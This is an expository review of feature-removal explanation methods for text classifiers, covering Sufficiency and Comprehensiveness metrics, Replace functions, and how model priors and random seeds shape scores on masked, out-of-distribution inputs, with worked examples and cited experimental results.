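# How the Model Prior and Random Seed Shape Explanations, and Why Some Models Look Harder to Explain

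## How explanations by feature removal are made and scored

A feature importance explanation is a score or selection that indicates which parts of an input mattered to a machine learning model's prediction. In text, the parts are usually tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in images they are patches of pixels. Developers use these explanations to check what a model relies on. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on posts outside its training data. The explanations of its predictions highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, nearly all of them in the "Atheism" class, and a classifier that relies on it will fail outside this dataset.

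Most methods for producing these explanations, and most tests of their quality, remove parts of the input and record how the model's confidence changes. The resulting scores can differ between models that are about equally accurate. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) trained classifiers on SNLI, a data set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The best of ten standard models, trained only on complete sentences, labelled 85.84 per cent of the test pairs correctly. The best of ten counterfactual-trained (CT) models, which had also trained on copies with random words removed, labelled 85.08 per cent correctly. But on one common explanation metric the standard models scored nearly 16 points better, as if their predictions were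 much easier to explain. The metric depends on how the models handle sentence pairs with most of the words missing, which nobody needs them to label, and this may account for the gap.

### Replace functions

A network needs numbers at every position, so a removed token has to be replaced with something. Hase and colleagues call the rule for choosing the replacement the Replace function, and they call the altered input a counterfactual input. They write an explanation as a string of ones and zeros, *e*, with a 1 for every token to keep and a 0 for every token to remove. Replace(*x*, *e*) is then the input *x* after the removal. If a method gives each token a graded score, its output can be converted to this form by assigning 1 to the top-scoring tokens and 0 to the rest.

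They compared five Replace functions for Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, the language model behind most of their classifiers:

- **Attention mask.** The token stays in the sequence, but the network's attention mechanism, which passes information between positions, gives it zero weight. The remaining tokens keep their original position numbers.
- **Marginalise.** A language model fills the gaps with likely words several times over, and the classifier's prediction is a weighted average over the filled-in versions. With ten fillings per input this took more than ten times as long as the other functions.
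- **MASK token.** A special placeholder symbol takes the place of each removed token.
- **Slice out.** The token disappears altogether, so the text gets shorter and later words move up.
- **Zero vector.** A row of zeros replaces the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network.

Each of these options defines the absence of a word differently, and none is neutral. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every method of this kind depends on such a choice and that researchers should report theirs. Researchers often choose for convenience. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, deleted words because deletion was popular, and conceded in a footnote that this could produce inputs unlike the training data. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, used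 the MASK token for most of their models but an end-of-sequence marker for GPT-2, which has no MASK token.

### Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness

The two metrics at issue took their present form in a benchmark for text classifiers, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built from seven data sets where people had marked the passages that support the right answer. Zhou and Shah called them by far the most widely used metrics of their type. Let $f(x)_{\hat y}$ be the probability that model *f* gives to the class $\hat y$ which it predicts for the full input. Then

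$$\text{Sufficiency} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(\text{only the selected features})_{\hat y}$$

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(\text{everything except the selected features})_{\hat y}$$

The second term in both formulas is the model's confidence on a counterfactual input, Replace(*x*, *e*), and the formulas differ only in which tokens they keep. Low Sufficiency is good because the selected features alone nearly restore the original confidence, while high Comprehensiveness is good because the model loses confidence without them.

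Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative with confidence 0.95, and the explanation is the single word "terrible". Given only that word, the classifier's confidence in the negative label is 0.90, so Sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, or 5 points. Given the review without "terrible", its confidence is 0.30, so Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, or 65 points. If the explanation were "film" instead, the confidence might be 0.55 on the word alone and 0.93 on the rest of the review, for a Sufficiency of 40 points and a Comprehensiveness of 2. Lower Sufficiency and higher Comprehensiveness are better, so "film" would be the worse explanation on both measures.

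Results depend on how many tokens an explanation may select, so Hase and colleagues average over several sizes. For Sufficiency they keep 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens, so the smallest test keeps one token of a twenty-token review; for Comprehensiveness they keep 95, 90, 80 and 50 per cent. DeYoung and colleagues used the same steps plus one at 1 per cent. A misprint in the 2021 paper's formal objective puts "arg max" in front of the average Sufficiency and "arg min" in front of Comprehensiveness, which would select the worst explanations. The paper's prose and result tables correctly treat low Sufficiency and high Comprehensiveness as better.

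Sufficiency can also be negative. If "terrible" alone gave 0.99, the score would be −4 points, because the classifier would be more confident about one word than about the whole review. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that if *c* is the confidence on the full input, Comprehensiveness must lie between *c* − 1 and *c*. Sufficiency has the same limits after correcting for that paper's reversed sign. At a confidence of 0.95, Sufficiency therefore cannot fall below −5 points, and a strongly negative average implies that the model was unsure about the complete texts. On Evidence Inference, a data set of clinical trial reports, the best search method of Hase and colleagues reached −20.76 with standard models, so those models' confidence on whole reports cannot have averaged more than about 79 per cent. The fragments may have left out evidence that pointed the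 other way, or the models may simply be erratic on fragments, and the score alone does not show which.

Both metrics are still in use, often in modified form. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts changed predictions, whereas the original metrics measure confidence. In the two-class review example, removing "terrible" flips the label and keeping only that word does not, so the explanation passes both tests. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) work with the text-generating language models Llama and Mistral and start from a "soft" version of the metrics. It keeps each token with a probability equal to its importance score and measures how far the model's distribution over the next token shifts. They noticed that a method that assigns higher scores on average keeps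 more of the text and can look better for that reason alone, so they rescale the scores until every method keeps the same expected share. The soft version was partly meant to avoid unnatural inputs, but each random draw still replaces whole token embeddings with zeros, as the zero-vector function does.

### How methods find explanations

LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of a text, each with a random set of words removed, and records the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. Each word's coefficient in the linear model is its importance score.

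*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces Integrated Gradients, which starts from a baseline input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image or a row of zero embeddings. The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up, for each feature, how steeply the model's output changes along the way. The scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the real input and the baseline.

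Search methods optimize the metric directly by trying many selections of tokens and keeping the one that scores best. Random search picks the selections at random. Parallel Local Search, introduced by Hase and colleagues, starts from ten random selections and repeatedly swaps kept tokens for removed ones, accepting a swap only if it improves the score. It runs the model at most 1,000 times.

Simpler methods exist too. Occlusion removes one word at a time and records the change in the model's output. SHAP uses a calculation from game theory to credit each word with its average contribution across different combinations of the other words. Vanilla gradients measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each token's embedding.

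Of these methods, only vanilla gradients use the real input alone. The rest run the network on inputs with parts missing, or on points between a baseline and a real text that don't correspond to any text. Altered inputs are therefore used twice, once when a method makes the explanation and again when a metric scores it. Search methods combine the two steps by looking for the explanation that scores best, and they do very well on the metrics. On a sentiment classifier, Zhou and Shah found that a systematic search reached a Comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a Sufficiency of 0.020, against 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME, and 0.218 and 0.212 for random scores. They considered whether the search might be exploiting quirks of the model, and found no strong evidence of it in that case. Still, if a network does respond oddly to fragments of text, a method that searches for the best-scoring fragment is the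 most likely to find those responses.

### Faithfulness and unfamiliar inputs

The metrics are a stand-in for faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate this from plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but misdescribes the model. In experiments, a method can do better on one quality and worse on the other. DeYoung and colleagues (2019) found that, on film reviews, the model's attention weights agreed better than LIME's scores with the passages people had marked (0.417 against 0.280 on a scale up to 1), while LIME had the better Comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129).

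Nobody can check faithfulness directly, because anyone who already knew how the network reached its prediction would not need the explanation. Removal tests instead rely on the idea that if the features mattered, removing them should change the prediction. This works only if the change comes from losing those features and not from how unusual the altered input looks. Sundararajan and colleagues noted in 2017 that scores might drop simply because the altered image was unlike anything in the network's training data. This was one reason they justified their method by axioms instead of experiments.

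An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not come from the distribution of data on which the model was trained or fine-tuned. For a fine-tuned model, Hase and colleagues take the fine-tuning data as the reference. BERT's pretraining consists largely of predicting words hidden behind MASK tokens, but a BERT classifier fine-tuned on complete reviews sees no MASK tokens during fine-tuning, so a masked review counts as OOD. In contrast, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that learns to generate text by restoring masked tokens, so masked text is ordinary training material for it. Whether a Replace function produces OOD inputs therefore depends on both the function and the model.

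When the task data offer no guidance on an input, the network still returns a prediction. Something else must determine that prediction, possibly the model prior or the random seed. The model prior is whatever inclines a model towards certain predictions before it sees the task data. It includes the architecture, regularisation (penalties that discourage extreme solutions), other training settings and, for a fine-tuned model, its pretraining. The random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data. Two training runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, even if the resulting models make the same predictions on nearly every ordinary input.

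### Ranking explanations and ranking models

Researchers use these metrics to rank explanations of a single model, for instance to decide whether LIME or Integrated Gradients describes a classifier better. They also use them to rank models and conclude that one is easier to explain than another. The comparison of standard and CT models is of the second kind, which requires more of the metrics.

Edin and colleagues show why with two models small enough to work out by hand. Each adds up four features, all equal to 1, with these weights:

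| Model | Weights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Both models output 1.0, and each model's weights are a perfectly faithful explanation of it. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in output as features are removed from heaviest to lightest. For A the drops are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75, the highest score any explanation of A could get. For B they are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Sufficiency here removes the lightest features first. Model B scores better on both metrics only because it concentrates its weight on one feature.

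Trained networks also have such ceilings. Edin and colleagues found in 2024 that the highest attainable score averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. They proposed rescaling each score by the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input, and they recommend this even for models that differ only in their random seed. In nine of ten comparisons, rescaling changed the rankings of models more than the rankings of explanation methods. For Comprehensiveness on news articles, for example, the correlation between old and new rankings was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods.

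The method rankings are stable partly because, for any one model and input, the correction rescales all scores by the same rule and so cannot change their order. Only rankings based on averages over many inputs can change. The stability is therefore not evidence that OOD inputs do not harm the rankings. OOD inputs also do not explain the gap between A and B, which are sums with fixed weights and never had any training data. Edin and colleagues list the 2021 paper by Hase and colleagues among eleven studies whose comparisons between models may mislead for this reason. A gap in scores between a standard model and a CT model could come from odd behaviour on unfamiliar fragments, from a difference in how many words each model uses and how it combines them, or from both.

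## The theoretical argument: why the prior and the seed decide predictions on unfamiliar inputs

### Lost information or an unfamiliar input

For years the standard objection to removal tests was that performance could fall either because the removal destroyed information or because the altered inputs were unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured both effects in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels evidently held enough information to label most of the images, so lost information explains only a small part of the first network's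 drop in accuracy. The rest came from distribution shift, since that network had never trained on images that were nine-tenths flat colour.

Hooker and colleagues argued that without retraining, nobody can tell the two causes apart, so a steep fall in accuracy does not show that the removed pixels mattered. Their procedure, ROAR, therefore retrains the model after each removal.

Hase and colleagues share the worry about OOD inputs but reject this way of putting it. A trained network's weights are fixed, so if its confidence drops when someone replaces certain words, only the replacement can have caused the drop. One can ask what would have happened if such inputs had been familiar, but a network familiar with them would have had different training data and different weights, so it would not be the model being explained.

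An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues shows why this distinction matters. Each data point has 16 features, but only four carry information about the label. A random disturbance, much larger than the signal, affects all 16 in different proportions. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and, without retraining it, removed the twelve uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly, which they counted against testing without retraining because the worst possible ranking had scored well. But the formula behind the data implies that the fitted model puts weight on those twelve features. The model can use them to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four, which it can't do once they are removed. The test therefore correctly showed which features this model used, though it was misleading about which ones carry information about the label.

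The objection therefore has force for explanations of a single model. If every drop in confidence is a real fact about the model, so is a drop on an OOD input, and anyone who objects to OOD inputs has to explain what is wrong with reporting it.

### What people expect an explanation to reflect

Hase and colleagues answer that the score may be accurate and people may still misunderstand what it means. They take this idea from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which studies classifiers built in two parts. A selector picks some words from a text, and a predictor labels the text from those words alone. Researchers had treated the selected words as a faithful explanation by construction, because the predictor has no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that the selector could determine the label itself and encode it in the positions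 of the words, for instance by picking words near the beginning for one class and near the end for the other.

To see whether this was possible in practice, they trained a separate classifier on the pattern of selected positions, without the words. On film-review sentences with two labels, it scored up to 62.8 per cent, against 50 for guessing. On news articles with four topics, it scored up to 42.4 per cent, against 25. This shows that nothing in the design prevents the predictor from using the positions, though, as they acknowledged, it does not prove that the predictor does so.

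Someone who reads the selected words will assume that their meaning led to the decision. If their positions led to it instead, the explanation is still faithful in the technical sense, but the reader forms a false belief. Jacovi and Goldberg call such an explanation misaligned because it conveys information about the causes of a decision in one way and people interpret it in another. Hase and colleagues call this social misalignment.

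In Jacovi and Goldberg's cases, the mismatch lies in how a system reached its decision on a particular input. Hase and colleagues extend the idea to why the trained network has the weights it has. They suggest that a typical person who has heard the usual description of feature importance expects an explanation to reflect how the model has learned to treat features as evidence for or against a decision. Whether this is the right expectation is a separate dispute. An explanation meets it when only the data and the training algorithm, acting on an untrained model, cause the score. It falls short to the extent that the score depends on the model prior or the random seed, which nobody meant to ask about. A causal diagram in the paper shows these possible influences on the explanation of one prediction.

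The prior and the seed also affect predictions on ordinary inputs, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that fine-tuned language models can match in overall accuracy while disagreeing about individual test items. But on ordinary inputs, training limits this effect by pushing every run towards the same labels. Consistent with this, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that models trained from different seeds came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent tokens than on rare ones. On OOD inputs, the data lose their influence while the prior and the seed keep theirs, so these unexpected causes dominate. Hase and colleagues make the same criticism of metrics such as Sufficiency.

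The conclusion is a matter of degree, and it depends on the factual premise that training data have little influence on what a network does with masked text. We can check this premise exactly in the simplest cases.

### A classifier that never saw a MASK

Hase and colleagues imagine a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative, with a sentiment dictionary as its training data. Someone then explains its predictions by replacing the word with the MASK token. Since each input is one word long, every counterfactual input is the same lone MASK, and the importance of a word is

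$$f(\text{word})_{\hat y} - f(\text{MASK})_{\hat y}$$

Every explanation uses the second term, but no labelled example contained a MASK. Hase and colleagues conclude that the model prior and other training settings largely determine the second term.

A logistic model, far simpler than BERT, makes the point exact. The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not come from an experiment. Let the model give each token *j* a weight $w_j$ and predict "positive" with probability

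$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j x_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $x_j$ is the number of times the token occurs in the input, and *b* is a bias that applies to every input. Gradient descent on the usual loss changes each weight in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (p_n - y_n)\, x_{nj}$$

where $y_n$ is 1 for a positive training word and 0 for a negative one. Because MASK never occurs in training, its $x_{nj}$ is always 0, and so is its gradient. The weight ends where it began.

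Suppose the bias is 0. A run whose seed gave MASK an initial weight of +1.5 predicts "positive" for the lone MASK with probability 0.82, and a run that started at −1.5 predicts it with probability 0.18. The two runs may still make the same prediction for every word in the dictionary. If both predict "positive" for "delightful" with probability 0.90, the word's importance is 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08 in the first run and 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72 in the second.

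For a negative word predicted with equal confidence, the figures are reversed, with 0.72 in the first run and 0.08 in the second. In the first run, negative words therefore seem to matter a great deal and positive words hardly at all, while the second run shows the opposite. This makes comparisons between classes and between models unreliable. Both runs still rank the positive words in the same order, because within each run the same number is subtracted from every score in a class.

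Longer texts magnify the effect. Suppose the model labels a twenty-word review positive with confidence 0.90, and a test keeps one word and masks the other nineteen. The masks add 28.5 to the sum inside σ in one run and subtract 28.5 in the other, far more than any ordinary word could offset. Confidence on the masked review is practically 1 in the first run and practically 0 in the second. Sufficiency is then −10 points in the first and 90 points in the second, the two ends of its possible range, whichever word the explanation keeps. One model would look as easy to explain as possible and the other as hard as possible, even though they have identical weights for every real word.

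Real initial weights are usually much closer to zero than 1.5. With a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, a single MASK gives 0.52 or 0.48, a negligible difference, but nineteen MASKs still move the sum up or down by 1.9.

Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, changes the cause. It shrinks every weight a little at each step, and for MASK there are no data to pull the weight back. If each step removes a thousandth of the weight, and the prediction for "delightful" stays at 0.90, the two runs develop as follows:

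| Training steps | MASK prediction, start at +1.5 | MASK prediction, start at −1.5 | Importance of "delightful" in the two runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.08 and 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.27 and 0.53 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 and 0.40 |

By the end, the seed no longer affects the result. But the final 0.40 depends on the designer's choices as well as the data, because the MASK prediction used to calculate it follows from the choice of a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. A penalty centred on some other value would give a different importance. Agreement between seeds therefore does not prove that an explanation reflects what the model learned.

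Large language models contain something close to this idle weight. Developers fix a model's vocabulary before they train it, and some tokens rarely appear in the training text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain that the input embedding of such a token stays at its initial value or, with weight decay, shrinks towards zero. They confirmed under-trained tokens in models from GPT-2 to Llama 3, typically 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary. These tokens can trigger garbled output. In models that use the same embedding table to read and predict tokens, however, every training step adjusts every row, including the rows of tokens that never appear. The exact result holds only for a parameter that MASK alone uses.

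### From one weight to a whole network

A theorem by Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, extends the bookkeeping to networks of any depth. Let $f_0(x)$ be the output on an input *x* before training and $f_T(x)$ the output afterwards. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, restate the theorem, which splits the final output into a starting value and a contribution $c_i(x)$ from each of the *N* training examples:

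$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) + \frac{c_1(x) + \dots + c_N(x)}{N}, \qquad c_i(x) = -\int_0^T \ell'_i(t)\,K_t(x_i, x)\,dt$$

Here $\ell'_i(t)$ is the slope of the loss on training example *i* at time *t*, so it is large while the model still gets that example wrong. $K_t(x_i, x)$ is the dot product of the gradients for $x_i$ and *x*. It measures how much a weight change that alters the output on $x_i$ also alters the output on *x*. Domingos calls the first term the prior model, and gradient descent adds the rest.

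Training examples affect the output at *x* only through *K*. If *K* is zero for all of them, the output stays at the value the initial weights gave it. In the logistic model, with *f* as the sum inside σ, *K* is the number of ways to pair a token in one input with the same token in the other, plus one for the bias. A lone MASK shares no token with any training word, so it receives only the bias correction, which is the same for every input. Domingos also shows that a regularisation penalty adds a term to the prior part of the formula. Under weight decay, this term shrinks the initial MASK weight in the table.

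Domingos proved the result for infinitely small training steps. In 2026, Guo and colleagues extended it to several common optimisers, including Adam. Their version approximates the expected output, with an error that shrinks as the learning rate does. It assumes smooth networks, which excludes those built from ReLU units (which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero).

The argument of Hase and colleagues depends on *K* being small for masked text, which the formula does not show. Nearly all the weights in a deep network take part in processing every input, whether it is a masked review or a complete one. Guo and colleagues stress that two inputs can be far apart by ordinary measures of distance and still close in terms of gradients. So the training data may strongly influence the model's outputs on OOD inputs. This influence is a side effect, because fitting complete reviews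 also changes the outputs on masked ones. It is unclear whether such a side effect counts as something the model "learned". The data caused it, which satisfies the causal diagram, but no training example showed whether the result was right. The seed also affects the result, because *K* depends on the path the weights took during training.

### What BERT knows about MASK before the task

BERT's pretraining further weakens the lone-MASK example. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained the network on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They chose 15 per cent of the tokens at random, replaced 80 per cent of those with MASK, and trained the network to recover the originals. About one token in eight was therefore a MASK, so BERT's embedding for it is well trained. Because MASK would not appear in fine-tuning, they reduced the mismatch by leaving some of the chosen tokens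 unchanged and replacing others with random words.

Pretraining only partly prepares BERT for these inputs. It used scattered masks in running text, whereas the strictest Sufficiency test masks 95 per cent of the tokens, and a lone MASK has no context at all. Pretraining also used no sentiment labels, so the response to a lone MASK is partly learned, but from general text and for another purpose. The example still holds because pretraining is part of the model prior, but it is weaker, since a prior learned from billions of words differs from a weight that was set at random and never updated.

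Pretraining also limits how the seed can affect predictions. Every fine-tuning run starts from the same pretrained weights and adds one new layer, which turns a summary vector of 768 numbers (in the smaller of the two BERT models) into class scores. The seed sets the initial values of that layer and the order of the data. If the pretrained layers stayed frozen, the gradient of the new layer would be a weighted sum of the training examples' summary vectors, so training could change the layer only along directions that those vectors span. If part of a masked input's summary vector lay outside the span, the initial random weights would determine how that part affected the class scores. This is the same argument as in the logistic case, with directions in place of tokens. With thousands of varied examples, little may lie outside the span, and the data would then determine even the response to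 MASK, although training is slow along directions in which the examples barely differ. In actual fine-tuning the pretrained layers change too, so this calculation is only a guide.

The seed can have large effects on predictions even when it controls only a small part of training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times. Accuracy was nearly equal across runs on familiar sentence pairs but ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent on one unfamiliar kind. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the runs differed only in the starting weights of the new layer and in the randomness of the batches. The test sentences were complete and grammatical, so the result does not carry over directly to text full of gaps.

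### How networks extrapolate

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that networks often behave predictably where the training data don't determine the answer, whereas Hase and colleagues assume that their behavior there is arbitrary. Kang, Setlur and colleagues trained networks on eight data sets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisier photographs, or sketches of objects that appeared as photographs in training. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions moved closer to a single constant, the one that minimizes training loss when the input is ignored. For a classifier trained with the usual loss, this constant prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency among the training labels.

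Kang and colleagues traced the effect to how signals travel through the layers. Weight matrices respond mainly to the few directions in which training inputs lie. An unfamiliar input lines up poorly with those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the biases, which do not depend on the input, largely determine the output. When they calculated a network's output with the signal at a late layer set to exactly zero, it closely matched the class frequencies.

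This would change the sentiment example a good deal. With equal numbers of positive and negative words in the dictionary, the lone MASK would get 0.50 under every seed, and "delightful" would have an importance of 0.40. If 70 per cent of the words were positive, MASK would get 0.70. A positive word predicted at 0.90 would then have an importance of 0.20, and a negative word predicted at 0.10 would have an importance of 0.60. These figures are sensible because they measure how far each word moves the prediction from the base rate. The seed would hardly matter, but the prior still would, because the architecture and the loss function make the network fall back on a constant. The value of that constant would come from the data.

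There are reasons to doubt that predictions on masked text also move toward the constant. Kang and colleagues did not test masked text, and only one of their eight data sets was text. It used Amazon reviews by users who did not appear in the training data, and the classifier was a small relative of BERT. To strengthen the shift, they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model got wrong. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may itself have brought the predictions closer to the constant.

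Kang and colleagues also reported exceptions. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, its predictions moved towards the constant if the images were blurred, but away from it, to higher ages, if they were speckled with noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A Replace function could go wrong in the same way if its filler resembles something the network treats as evidence. The researchers also altered images of handwritten digits to mislead a classifier. These images were more unfamiliar than the originals, yet the predictions on them lay further from the constant, possibly because the alterations had aligned the signal with the weights. Search methods for explanations also select inputs for their effect on the model, though less strongly, so the fragment that a search returns may not move the prediction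 back to the class frequencies, even if a typical fragment does.

Other theory suggests that networks don't always fall back on a safe default. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that very wide ReLU networks become linear along any direction leading away from the origin. Their outputs can then grow without limit, so a classifier's confidence can approach certainty far from its training data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured the same growth in a network built from GELU units, a smoother alternative to ReLU. But these results concern inputs of ever greater magnitude. Masked text is unfamiliar because of its combination of tokens, while the numbers that represent each token stay within their usual range or drop to zero, which is closer to the situation that Kang and colleagues studied.

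Transformers have a further safeguard in layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such step keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network within bounds, however far the input lies from the training data. It also shows that without this step, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. Small networks trained from five seeds matched the theory. This is a clear case of the prior shaping predictions where there are no data, because the designer decides whether to include the step.

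The guarantee covers the average over random initialisations, though, and a single network can deviate from that average. In the theory that Ziomek and colleagues use, a trained network's output on a new input still contains the untrained network's output on that input, much as in Domingos's formula. The average depends on the architecture and the data, and each network's deviation from it depends on the seed. The guarantee also depends on how gradient descent arrives at its solution, because Ziomek and colleagues proved that some of the weights that fit the training data equally well give unbounded outputs even with layer normalisation.

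Training data can set the default more directly. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) studies questions that go beyond what a language model knows. The models' wrong answers tended to mirror the responses attached to unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data, and changing those responses, for instance to "I don't know", changed how the models answered new unfamiliar questions. The models had learned how to respond to unfamiliar inputs from the few in their training data. A sentiment classifier fine-tuned only on complete reviews has no examples with gaps to learn from in this way.

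These accounts predict different results when only the seed varies. If leftover initial weights decide the response to masked text, runs should disagree far more on masked text than on complete text. If models fall back on a default of the kind Kang and colleagues describe, runs should agree, and their confidence on heavily masked text should be close to the class frequencies. If pretraining decides the response, classifiers fine-tuned from the same BERT should resemble one another on masked text, whatever their confidence, and differ from classifiers fine-tuned from another pretrained model.

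## Experiments on models that differ only in their random seed

Most experiments that vary only the random seed compare the models' explanations, not their confidence on altered inputs. If two models make the same predictions but get different explanations, something other than the task data must account for the difference. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ran this test on text classifiers in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, and later studies extended it to ten or more seeds and to tables of measurements. Explanations differed in every study, but the cause is harder to establish. A seed can change an explanation because the model responds arbitrarily to unfamiliar inputs, or because several features carry the same evidence and ordinary data don't determine which of them the model relies on. A better Replace function might fix the first problem but can't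 fix the second.

### Two trained models and an untrained one

Zafar and colleagues used four data sets: financial news headlines, single sentences from film reviews, complete film reviews, and short biographies labelled with one of 28 occupations. For each data set, they built classifiers on four pretrained encoders (networks that turn text into vectors): BERT, its variant RoBERTa, and a smaller "distilled" version of each. They added two new layers on top of each encoder and trained these along with at most the last two encoder layers, so the rest of the encoder kept its pretrained weights.

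For each of the sixteen combinations, Zafar and colleagues trained a second model with the same data and settings but different initial weights in the added layers. The two models in each pair gave the same label to between 88 and 98 per cent of the test inputs. Each method explains the predicted class, so they compared explanations only on inputs where both models predicted the same class. For comparison, they also made an untrained model with the first model's encoder and new random weights in the added layers.

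To compare two explanations, they took the top 25 per cent of tokens from each and calculated the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in at least one. One of their examples begins "at heart the movie is a deftly wrought suspense yarn". Both trained models labelled it positive, and each list had six tokens. The lists shared only "at" and "yarn", two of the ten distinct tokens, so the overlap was 20 out of 100. Two random lists from a long text would score about 14.

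The averages over all sixteen combinations were as follows:

| Method | Runs the model on altered inputs? | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanilla gradients | No | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | Slightly altered | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | Yes | 65 | 29 |

The paper's text describes both figures for vanilla gradients as comparisons with the untrained model, but its tables show that the 68 comes from comparing the two trained models with each other.

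An overlap of 56 means that roughly seven in ten of one model's top tokens are also among the other's. That is far above chance, but someone relying on the explanations would still see different words highlighted depending on the seed. Only SHAP clearly distinguished a second trained model from an untrained one. Its average of 29 drops to 25 without an outlier of 85 for RoBERTa on complete film reviews, where the untrained model seems to have predicted the same label for every input.

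The gradient results look worse than they are because the untrained model shares the first model's entire encoder, including any layers that training adjusted, while the second trained model shares only the layers that stayed frozen. If the encoder largely determines which tokens the output is sensitive to, vanilla gradients will look similar regardless of how the added layers use the encoder's output. The comparison with the untrained model also uses fewer inputs. On the biographies, the trained models were right 86 per cent of the time and the untrained ones at most 3 per cent, so they could have agreed on no more than 17 per cent of the texts.

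The overlap between two trained models also varied with the pretrained encoder. For Integrated Gradients, it averaged 40 with RoBERTa and 74 with the distilled BERT on the same four data sets. This suggests that the model prior affects how much the seed matters, but Zafar and colleagues tuned each combination separately and sometimes froze the whole encoder, which could also cause the gap.

### Good scores for explanations of untrained models

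Zafar and colleagues also measured how well each explanation fitted its model. They replaced tokens with the unknown-word token, from most to least important, until the predicted label changed. The score is the percentage of tokens replaced by then, so a lower score means a better fit.

With BERT on film-review sentences, the untrained model's label changed after 26 per cent of the tokens in SHAP's ranking and 49 per cent in a random one. SHAP beat the random ranking on the untrained model in all sixteen combinations, though in one the difference was only 99 per cent against 100. The gradient methods usually beat it too, but on complete reviews with an untrained BERT classifier, Integrated Gradients needed 49 per cent of the tokens and a random ranking 42. Averaged over the sixteen combinations, SHAP needed 27 per cent for trained models and 28 per cent for untrained ones, so on this metric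 a classifier with random top layers is about as easy to explain as a trained one.

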